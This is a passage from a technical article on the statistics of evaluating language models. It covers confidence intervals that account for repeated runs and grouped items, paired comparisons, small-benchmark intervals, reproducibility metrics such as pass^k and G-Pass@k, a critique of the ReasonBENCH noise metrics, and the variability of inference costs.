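Statisticians call this ratio the *design effect*. In the example, ρ is 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 and the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √4 = 2. With 30 runs the factor would be 4.8, so the error grows with the number of runs. On the fixed-benchmark reading, the pooled variance is too large by a factor of (B + W)/W = 1/(1 − ρ). This factor is also 4 in the example, but it does not depend on the number of runs.

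### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

The same errors appear in real data. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, and submitted each solution to the site's automatic judge. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. The researchers dropped one problem because some responses were missing, which left 15,840 attempts at 99 problems.

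The population intervals come from a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A program draws 99 problems at random from the 99, allowing repeats. For each problem drawn, it draws five attempts from that problem's five, again allowing repeats. It then averages all the results, repeats the whole process 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

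For the median model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 on the population reading and too wide by a factor of 1.96 on the fixed-benchmark reading. These medians exclude two models with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. At the median intraclass correlation of 0.744, the expected factor on the population reading is √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99. The table gives the full width of each interval, in percentage points, for the running example and three of the models with the detailed prompt.

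| System | Mean | Intraclass correlation | Population | Pooled | Fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60.0% | 0.75 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 18.2 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 18.6 | 8.4 | 1.9 |

Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling three of their models, so that they knew the true accuracy. Pooled intervals contained the true population accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Fixed-benchmark intervals contained it only 12% to 48% of the time, so a tester who reads one as a claim about new problems can be badly wrong.

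The correlations were high because, on average, a model's five attempts were either all correct or all incorrect on 79.7% of the problems. Attempts will not agree this often on every test. The researchers used a low temperature, 0.3, and expect more variation between attempts at higher temperatures. The mixed results of Qwen-3.8-Max on *GameLogicBench* imply an intraclass correlation of only about 0.53.

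Zhou and colleagues then ranked the 16 models and compared each with the next one down. At the 95% level, 12 of these 15 pairs were indistinguishable. The top three models, which scored 84.0% to 86.7%, could have been in any order. The three distinguishable pairs had gaps of about 7 to 8 points.

That result applies to the population reading. On the fixed-benchmark reading, the variances Zhou and colleagues published are small enough to separate nine of the 15 pairs, though one only narrowly. For example, Qwen-Plus scored 63.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. Qwen-Plus was very probably better on these 99 problems, but GPT-4.1 could easily score higher on another 99 problems of the same kind.

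### Items that come in groups

The population formula assumes items are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may fail most of the questions about it. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such benchmarks. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean score, the calculation is

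clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. A product is positive when both items came out above the mean or both below it, so the variance increases when items in a group succeed and fail together. For Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one.

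Pooling repeated attempts is the same mistake on a smaller scale, because the attempts at one item also form a group. The design effect formula therefore also applies to groups of items, with R replaced by the number of items per group and ρ by the correlation between items in a group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. When Qiu tested a small mathematics model on 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 99% to 51%.

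A bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised that share to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation in advance from other questions and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. These intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time on the designs with grouped problems.

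Groups matter less in some benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, but the project a task came from accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results for a typical system. With 40 tasks from two projects, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. On the fixed-benchmark reading, the items stay the same, so groups do not widen the interval as long as the attempts are independent.

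### Comparing two systems on the same items

Two systems that take the same test tend to find the same items hard. A tester can use this to measure the difference between them more precisely than either score. Suppose systems X and Y each attempt the same 100 items once, with these invented results:

| | Y correct | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X correct | 50 | 10 |
| X wrong | 2 | 38 |

X scores 60% and Y scores 52%, each with a standard error of about 5 points. If the tester treats the scores as independent, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and a confidence interval of −5.7 to 21.7 points. Since the interval includes zero, Y could be the better system.

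Miller advises subtracting the scores item by item first. The result is +1 for ten items, −1 for two and 0 for the other 88. The standard error of the average of these 100 differences is 3.4 points, so the interval runs from 1.4 to 14.6 and X is probably better. The gain comes from the covariance in the formula

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

which is positive when the systems tend to succeed on the same items.

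The 88 items on which the systems agree do not help decide which is better, so *McNemar's test*, from 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur 3.9% of the time.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided paired test to check whether compressing a model to run faster has reduced its accuracy. The compressed model's result usually differs from the original's on about 10% of items. At that rate and an accuracy of about 50%, ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty of the difference in accuracy by a factor of 2.2. Using the paired test, they could attribute a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama model to the compression, because a drop that large would occur by chance only about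 twice in 100,000 tests.

With repeated runs, the tester subtracts each model's average result on an item instead of single results. *Measuring all the noises* calculates the effect on HumanEval, which has 164 items. Without pairing, two models that each score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because pairing has already removed most of the variation in difficulty, and most of the remaining variation often comes from randomness between attempts.

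Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 model pairs in the LeetCode ranking, even though they used a paired bootstrap, which resampled the same problems for every model.

### Small benchmarks

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. One half of the AIME mathematics competition, for instance, has 15 problems. If a model solves all 15, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail. If it solves 14, the interval extends above 100%.

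Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracies. Even with 100 items, normal-approximation intervals with a nominal level of 95% contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. Better intervals are available in standard software:

- The *Wilson interval* contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed one. It therefore keeps a sensible width when the observed score is 100%.
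- The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a true accuracy only if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.
- A *Bayesian credible interval* starts from a prior distribution, here one in which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the results. After s successes and f failures, this gives a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside.

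| Method | 14 of 15 correct | 15 of 15 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 80.7% to 106.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70.2% to 98.8% | 79.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.1% to 99.8% | 78.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.8% to 98.4% | 79.4% to 99.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score. For paired comparisons and grouped items, only their Bayesian methods had close to the right coverage on small benchmarks. Their main simulations favour these methods somewhat, because they drew the simulated accuracies from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis used. When they tried other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's.

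The bootstrap does not solve the problem on very small benchmarks. If a model solves all 15 items, every resample is also perfect, and the interval again has zero width. Bootstrap intervals are more useful with about a hundred items and a complicated design. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with 99 problems and five runs, their two-stage bootstrap interval contained the true population accuracy about 95% of the time.

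None of these methods corrects for pooling. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled Wilson intervals for 495 attempts were wrong by a factor of two. With repeated runs, the tester needs a method that keeps attempts at the same item together, such as the two-stage bootstrap or a model with separate terms for items and attempts. Keller and colleagues fitted such a model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it depends on more assumptions about the data. All these intervals also assume that the tester chose the numbers of items and runs in advance, and did not stop when the score looked good.

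### Resampling runs alone

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping over the 30 runs of each configuration. They resampled runs but not items, so the intervals cover only the variation between runs on a fixed benchmark. The median width was below two percentage points.

With 30 runs instead of five, the fixed-benchmark interval in the running example would be 1.8 points wide, close to the widths in *ReasonBENCH*, but the population interval would still be 16.7 points wide. A narrow interval from 30 runs on 100 Game of 24 puzzles is good evidence of what the system would average on those puzzles in new runs, but it does not measure how the score would change with another 100 puzzles. A system that gave identical answers in every run would have a fixed-benchmark interval of zero width, even if the benchmark contained only ten items.

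Resampling runs is suitable for measuring run-to-run variation, but it can't establish that one reasoning strategy is better than another at puzzles or questions in general. To establish that, Potamitis and colleagues would have to resample the items as well, which they could do because they recorded a result for every item in every run.

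## Measures of reproducibility and how they differ

A confidence interval describes how well the tester knows the average, not how consistent the system is. Testers have several measures of consistency, and these can disagree about which of two systems is more reproducible. Four invented systems, each taking a benchmark of 100 items, show the differences:

- System A always solves the same 70 items and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 30.
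- System B solves every item with probability 0.7.
- System C always gives the same wrong answer to each of the 100 items.
- System D solves every item with probability 0.01.

Systems A and B both have a mean accuracy of 70%. System A solves the same 70% of items on every run, so someone who knows which items those are can rely on it for them, while System B has a 30% chance of failing on any given item.

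### Standard deviation of run scores

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the run scores. It is useful for estimating how much a published score might change if another laboratory reran the benchmark. The standard deviation is 0 for System A and √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, for System B.

On a benchmark of 10,000 items, System B's standard deviation would be only 0.46 points, although its individual answers would be just as unpredictable. Testers therefore cannot directly compare standard deviations from benchmarks of different sizes. If attempts are independent, multiplying the variance of the run scores by N removes the effect of size and estimates the within-item variance W. For System B, W is 0.21 on either benchmark.

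A low standard deviation can also come from consistent failure. System C has a standard deviation of 0, the same as System A. *ReasonBENCH* reports a case with a real model, DeepSeek R1, which scored zero on the sonnet benchmark in all ten runs.

Atil and colleagues did not report standard deviations because the scores from 20 runs each of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on college mathematics questions were not normally distributed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by contrast, the scores of 11 of the 12 configurations were consistent with a normal distribution. The standard deviation describes the spread in either case, but a tester can infer that about 95% of runs will fall within two standard deviations of the mean only if the distribution is roughly normal.

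### Relative measures

A spread of 2 points seems more serious around a mean of 10% than around a mean of 80%. The *coefficient of variation* takes this into account by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Potamitis and colleagues used it in the first version of *ReasonBENCH*. Their revision uses a similar measure, *Run Deviation*, which is the average over runs of

|xᵣ − x̄| / (x̄ + ε)

where xᵣ is the score of run r, x̄ is the mean of the run scores and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. System B has a coefficient of variation of 6.5% and a Run Deviation of 5.2%. Both would be ten times smaller on 10,000 items.

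These measures become very large when the mean is close to zero. System D usually solves none, one or two of its 100 items, so its run scores have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. Because its mean is also 1%, its coefficient of variation is 99% and its Run Deviation is 73%. A system that solved each item with probability 0.99 would have the same standard deviation but a coefficient of variation of 1%. If the tester counted failures instead of successes, the two systems' coefficients of variation would be swapped.

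This problem affects many of the results in *ReasonBENCH*, where 14 of 53 combinations of strategy and benchmark scored below 5%. Potamitis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare Run Deviation with their Run Noise metric, described below, which does not divide by the mean. The two metrics had similar values on average for strategies scoring between 20% and 50%, but Run Deviation was about 112 times larger for strategies scoring above zero and below 5%. *ReasonBENCH* averages Run Deviation over benchmarks, so one very low score can dominate the result. For example, a system with a Run Deviation of 5% on five benchmarks and 73% on the sixth would average 16%.

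The coefficients of variation in the first version probably include differences between a model's scores on different benchmarks, which would remain even if every rerun gave identical results. Qwen3-235B had a mean of 46.2% and a coefficient of 0.773, which implies a standard deviation of 36 points. On 50 items, the size of the smallest benchmarks, independent attempts cannot produce a standard deviation above 7.1 points.

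### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to compare the answers themselves. Atil and colleagues define the *total agreement rate* as the share of items on which every run gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct. A tester can calculate it even for questions that have no answer key.

Over five runs, Systems A and C both have an agreement rate of 100%. System B's is about 17%, because its answers rarely all match unless all five are correct. System D's could be as high as 95% if it gives the same wrong answer to an item each time, or close to zero if its wrong answers differ.

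High agreement can accompany low accuracy. Atil and colleagues gave models the same 100 college mathematics questions ten times at temperature 0. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer every time on 89% of the questions, but its median accuracy was only 38%. GPT-4o's answers matched across all ten runs on only 50% of the questions, and its median accuracy was 69%. GPT-4o was also correct in all ten runs on 44% of the questions, compared with 34% for GPT-3.5, so it was the more dependable model for a user who needs correct answers every time.

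The rate also depends on what counts as the same answer. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it never produced the same text all ten times. Agreement is harder to define for programming tasks because two different programs can both be correct.

### Succeeding every time: pass^k

When a system attempts the same item k times, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent, pass^k for an item with success rate p is pᵏ. System A's pass^5 is 70% and System B's is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, regardless of the benchmark's size.

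To estimate pass^k from R runs, a tester could raise each item's observed share of successes to the power k, but this gives results that are too high on average. For an item with a true success rate of 0.7, ten runs would give an average estimate of 24% for pass^5 instead of 17%. The unbiased estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn from the R recorded ones, without replacement, are all correct. If c of an item's R attempts were correct, the estimates are

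pass^k = average over items of C(c, k) / C(R, k)

pass@k = average over items of 1 − C(R − c, k) / C(R, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the earlier example of five items and four runs, the items succeeded 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. There are six ways to choose two runs from four, so the items' chances of success in both are 6/6, 3/6, 1/6, 0 and 0. Their average gives a pass^2 of 33%. The same method gives a pass@2 of 67%, and the mean accuracy is 50%.

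The within-item variance W is the average of p − p², so pass^2 equals mean accuracy minus W and pass@2 equals mean accuracy plus W. In the example, the estimate of W is 0.17, so pass^2 is 17 points below mean accuracy and pass@2 is 17 points above it.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports similar standard deviations in run scores for DeepSWE-preview (1.5 points) and Devstral-2 (1.1 points), but Devstral-2 was much more dependable on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview had a mean accuracy of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 had a mean accuracy of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

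The paper's introduction describes the gap between best-case and worst-case performance as at most 24.9 points, but its results section gives that figure as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be larger, and was 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

*ORAgentBench*, which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, shows a similar contrast. Three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a mean pass rate of 27.1% on 107 tasks. The agent passed 47 tasks (43.9%) at least once but only 14 (13.1%) every time. On the 34 hard tasks, it passed 11 at least once and only one every time. The largest reported standard deviation for any difficulty level was 6.5 points, on the 32 easy tasks. Eleven of those tasks had mixed results, which by chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.0 points. Run scores can therefore be fairly steady even when results change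 on a third of the tasks.

A consistent system can still have a low pass^k. A system that always solved the same 17 items and always failed the other 83 would have the same pass^5 as System B. Given a mean accuracy m, pass^k must lie between mᵏ, if all items are equally hard, and m, if each item is either always solved or always failed. For k = 5, this range is 0.5% to 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 10.3% to 63.5% for Devstral-2. A reader therefore needs the mean accuracy to interpret pass^k. The value of k should match the intended use, because pass^k falls as k rises unless every item has a success rate of 0 or 1.

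### Allowing some failures: G-Pass@k

Requiring every attempt to succeed is a strict standard, and it treats an item solved 15 times out of 16 the same as one never solved. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a measure that allows some failures. *G-Pass@k* with threshold τ is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts succeed. With k = 16 and τ = 0.75, for example, at least 12 attempts must succeed. The estimate again draws k attempts from the R recorded ones:

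G-Pass@k(τ) = average over items of Σⱼ C(c, j) × C(R − c, k − j) / C(R, k)

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. At τ = 1 this is pass^k, and as τ approaches zero it becomes pass@k. Liu and colleagues also define a summary measure, *mG-Pass@k*, which averages the values for thresholds above one half:

mG-Pass@k = (2/k) × Σᵢ G-Pass@k(i/k)

where i runs from k/2 + 1 to k when k is even.

Models from 2024 and early 2025 made 48 attempts at each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows four of these models and System B. The single-answer column gives greedy accuracy, except for o1-mini, where it gives the average of 20 attempts, and System B, where it gives mean accuracy.

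| Model | Single answer | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 | mG-Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1% | 76.3% | 67.3% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| System B (invented) | 70.0% | 97.4% | 45.0% | 0.3% | 40.4% |

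Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5 points higher than Mistral Large on single answers, but the two scored nearly the same when all 16 attempts had to succeed. A tester choosing between them would need to know whether users can tolerate occasional failures.

At a threshold of one half, the measure can favour an inconsistent system. System A scores 70% at every threshold, but System B scores 97% at this one because it solves nearly every item more often than not. The score at this threshold is useful for predicting the result of a majority vote over many attempts, but it is a poor measure of reproducibility. The summary measure, mG-Pass@k, gives System B 40%, well below System A. However, a system that always solved the same 40 items would also score 40%, so mG-Pass@k, like pass^k, should be reported with mean accuracy.

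Liu and colleagues also concluded that larger models are not necessarily more stable. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B had nearly the same greedy accuracy (51.7% and 50.8%) and nearly the same mG-Pass@16 (37.8% and 38.1%). Potamitis and colleagues found that larger models had smaller spreads, but the larger models in their comparisons were also more accurate. Both findings are consistent with stability increasing with accuracy instead of size.

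### Worst runs and low percentiles

The lowest run score, which a cautious tester may want to report, depends on the number of runs. For System B on 100 items, the lowest of ten runs would be about 63% on average, and the lowest of 30 about 61%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would grow from about 14 points to 19. Testers can compare lowest scores or gaps only if they used the same number of runs.

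A low percentile does not have this problem. The 5th percentile of System B's scores is 62%, so about one run in 20 scores that low or lower. But a tester needs many runs to estimate it, since ten runs will often include none that low. Like the standard deviation, it depends on the size of the benchmark. On 10,000 items, System B's 5th percentile would be 69.2%.

Atil and colleagues use a different worst case, in which a question counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all ten runs. This is the same as pass^10 estimated from ten runs. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B had a median accuracy of 31.5% but scored only 3.0% on this measure. It scored 75.0% on the corresponding best case, which counts a question as correct if the model answered it correctly in any run. The scores of actual runs varied much less, with the best and worst of the ten differing by at most about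 15 points across all the models and tasks.

The lowest score across runs is useful to a laboratory that will publish the result of a single run. It is less useful to someone who relies on a system for one important question, because their risk depends on how often the system fails on that question.

The table gives the theoretical values for the four systems, including System B on the longer benchmark. Standard deviations are in percentage points.

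| Measure | A | B | B, 10,000 items | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0% | 6.5% | 0.65% | undefined | 99% |
| Run Deviation | 0% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 73% |
| Agreement, five runs | 100% | 17% | 17% | 100% | 0–95% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| mG-Pass@16 | 70% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
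| 5th percentile of run scores | 70% | 62% | 69.2% | 0% | 0% |

Agreement, pass^5 and mG-Pass@16 do not change with the length of the benchmark, because the tester calculates them for each item and then averages them. Mean accuracy and pass^5 together are enough to distinguish System A from System B, and both from the two systems that almost never succeed. A tester who wants a measure of consistency that depends less on accuracy can add the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for System A and 0 for System B.

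### The noise metrics in *ReasonBENCH*

Potamitis and colleagues wanted to combine results from benchmarks of different difficulty. They first convert each run score x on benchmark b to a *z-score*,

z = (x − μ_b) / σ_b

where μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of all the run scores on that benchmark, from every system in the comparison. They then calculate two metrics for each system. *Run Noise* is the variance of its z-scores within each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. *Global Noise* is the variance of all its z-scores pooled together.

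Run Noise measures run-to-run variation, but its value depends on which other systems are in the comparison. If a tester runs only Systems A and B on one benchmark, many times each and equally often, System A might score 70% every time while System B's scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The standard deviation of all the scores together, σ_b, is then 3.2 points, and System B's Run Noise is 2. Adding System C, which always scores zero, raises σ_b to 33 points and lowers System B's Run Noise to 0.02. System B now appears a hundred times steadier, although its scores have not changed. Run Noise values from comparisons with different systems therefore cannot be compared directly.

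Potamitis and colleagues point out that Global Noise mainly measures how uneven a system's results are across benchmarks. If a system gives identical results in every run and scores one standard deviation above average on three benchmarks and one below on the other three, its Run Noise is 0 and its Global Noise is about 1. Calling this "noise" is misleading, because every rerun would reproduce the difference between benchmarks exactly.

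The researchers compared Run Noise with the standard deviation of run scores. The rank correlation was 0.90 for strategies but only 0.42 for models, because a few highly variable results, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, dominated the models' Run Noise. They conclude that no single noise metric can summarise a set of benchmarks like theirs.

### Published values that do not fit the formulas

The definitions limit how large Run Noise can be in relation to Global Noise. For a system with R runs on each of K benchmarks, the variation in its z-scores has one part within benchmarks and another between them:

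(RK − 1) × Global Noise = K(R − 1) × Run Noise + R × Σ (z̄_b − z̄)²

where z̄_b is the system's mean z-score on benchmark b and z̄ is its overall mean. The last term cannot be negative, so Run Noise can be at most (RK − 1)/(K(R − 1)) times Global Noise. With 30 runs on six benchmarks, this is 179/174, so Run Noise can be no more than 3% larger.

In the main results tables of the revised paper, however, Run Noise is several times larger than Global Noise. In the appendix, by contrast, the highest and lowest systems differ by about 1.4 in one comparison and 0.9 in the other for Global Noise, but by only 0.03 and 0.04 for Run Noise. These ranges are compatible with the formulas.

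The appendix also applies both metrics to spending and to the number of output tokens. For all nine strategies in those tables, Run Noise is smaller than Global Noise, as it should be. But among the models, GLM-4.5 Air has a Run Noise of 1.0172 and a Global Noise of 0.0033 for spending, a ratio of about 300. Unequal numbers of runs cannot explain this, because the ratio could not exceed about 25 even if one benchmark had only two runs and produced all the variation while the other five had 30 runs each.

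The Global Noise column for models most likely contains standard deviations in dollars or tokens instead of variances of z-scores. Its values in the token table range from 160 to 3,816, which is far too large for z-scores in a comparison of 15 models. The token values also convert to the dollar values at the listed prices, which variances of z-scores would not do. For o4-mini, the token table lists 1,145 and the dollar table lists 0.0050, and 1,145 output tokens at $4.40 per million cost $0.0050. For GPT-5 mini, the token table lists 984, and that many tokens at $2 per million cost $0.0020, which matches the dollar table.

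The software's package page does not settle the question. Potamitis and colleagues define both metrics there in words that match the formulas, but they still describe ten runs and an older set of ten models. They list folders for the strategies, the tasks and the scripts that run the experiments, but mention no script that calculates the noise metrics. Until they correct or explain the values, the published noise metrics are not a reliable basis for ranking models. The problem does not affect the run scores, so anyone with the item-level results can still calculate standard deviations and pass^k.

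The doubt about these values also applies to a classification that Potamitis and colleagues base on them. They plot Run Noise against Global Noise and divide the plot into four quadrants, according to whether a system is steady between runs and whether it is consistent across benchmarks. The models lie close to a single line, but the strategies occupy all four quadrants. The researchers conclude that a strategy's architecture predicts its quadrant.

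The distinction behind the quadrants is useful, because a developer would treat a weakness on one kind of task differently from answers that change between runs. The claim about prediction has much less support. The researchers sort ten strategies into five types of architecture, two of which contain only one strategy each, and ran all ten on the same small model. To test the claim, they would need to predict the quadrants of new strategies before running them.

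## Consistency of cost

When a system repeats an item, both its answer and the amount of money or tokens it uses can change. *Cost consistency* is how little that amount varies across repeats.

Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, so the cost of one call is

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

The price per token is fixed, but the number of output tokens is random. Reasoning models write "thinking" tokens before they answer, and the user pays for them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, sent models the same queries repeatedly and found that the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Strategies and agents add variation because a search may explore more or fewer branches, a failed tool call may lead to a retry, and an agent decides when to stop.

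An agent's cost can grow faster than its number of steps. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokenCast* that every call an agent makes incurs a new charge for the text accumulated from earlier calls. Suppose the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each later call has 1,000 more than the one before. Doubling the number of calls from ten to twenty then raises the total from 65,000 input tokens to 230,000, about 3.5 times as many.

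### Attempts, runs and solved items

The cost of a run of many independent attempts varies less, relative to its mean, than the cost of a single attempt. Suppose an attempt at any item costs $0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.15, so the coefficient of variation is 150%. A run of 100 independent attempts then costs $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.15 × √100 = $1.50, so its coefficient of variation is only 15%. A tester who reports 15% describes the run correctly, but a user who asks a single question faces a coefficient of variation of 150%.

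Neither figure takes account of whether the answer was right. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the expected cost of a correct solution as

cost per solved item = expected cost of an attempt / probability of success

because independent attempts with success probability p need 1/p tries on average. A system that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $0.05 per solved item. One that costs $0.03 and succeeds 75% of the time costs $0.04, so it is cheaper despite its higher price per attempt. It is also less likely to run up a large bill. If every attempt costs the same, the first system needs more than $0.10 to solve an item 7.8% of the time, and the second only 1.6% of the time.

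The formula assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and that retrying can help. If the 40% system always solves the same items and never solves the others, the solvable items cost $0.02 each and the others can't be solved at any price. Dividing a benchmark's total cost by the number of correct answers still gives $0.05, but that is the average cost per correct answer, not the cost of solving a particular item.

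The total cost should include attempts that return nothing. On the RNA-folding task that Wiedmann and colleagues gave to agents, 61.7% of attempts finished, so the total cost per finished attempt was 1.6 times the average cost of an attempt.

### Summaries for a long-tailed cost

A cost cannot fall below zero, but it can be many times the average. In the example with a mean of $0.10, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is −$0.20 to $0.40, which poorly describes what a user will pay. If the costs follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), the median is about $0.055 and the 95th percentile is $0.33. The *budget-overrun rate*, the share of attempts that cost more than a set limit, is then 12% for a limit of $0.20. Testers still need the mean, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected total bill.

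Recent models' costs follow this pattern. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave three models the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Claude Sonnet 5, set to high reasoning effort, attempted each problem five times, and the other two models attempted each once.

| Model | Correct | Mean cost | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
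| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.018 | $0.051 | $0.089 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.042 | $0.317 | $0.587 | $0.087 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.105 | $0.727 | $1.989 | $0.216 |

These percentiles reflect both differences between problems, some of which need more reasoning than others, and differences between repeated attempts at the same problem. On one problem, five identical requests to Sonnet cost between $0.0006 and $0.39 each, a factor of about 600. The cheap attempts gave wrong answers and the expensive one was correct. Moon picked this problem as an illustration after seeing the results, so it is not typical.

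Moon also ran Sonnet 5 without specifying the effort, which according to the documentation gives the same high setting. The median cost was nearly the same, but with the explicit setting the mean was 15% higher and the 95th percentile was $0.317 instead of $0.244, a difference that a comparison of medians would have missed. The gap may come from the form of the request or from the order, since Moon always queued the explicit version first.

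Estimating high percentiles requires many different items. Moon decided in advance to report a 95th percentile only with at least 20 items and a 99th only with at least 100. Repeated attempts at the same item did not count towards these minimums.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn cost consistency into a score between 0 and 1. They calculate the coefficient of variation of each resource, such as money, time or number of calls, over five attempts at a task, and take

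resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

A system that always uses the same amount scores 1, a coefficient of 33% gives 0.72, and a coefficient of 150% gives 0.22. Like pass^k, the score does not depend on the length of the benchmark. But five attempts often include none of the rare expensive ones, and a reader can't convert the score back into dollars. In tests of 15 models, resource use varied especially widely on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. For most models, resource use was less consistent on the harder tasks.

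### Coding agents

The largest of these measurements of agents is in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times with the same agent software. For the same model and task, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and token use differed by up to a factor of 30. Ouyang and colleagues, who reran 48 tasks with GPT-5.4, also report that token use can differ by more than a factor of ten between attempts at one task.

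If costs are roughly log-normal, a twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four attempts corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about a third. The total for 500 equally expensive tasks would then vary by only about 1.5% from run to run, or somewhat more if a few tasks account for most of the cost. An organisation that runs thousands of tasks can therefore budget fairly accurately, but a user with one task cannot.

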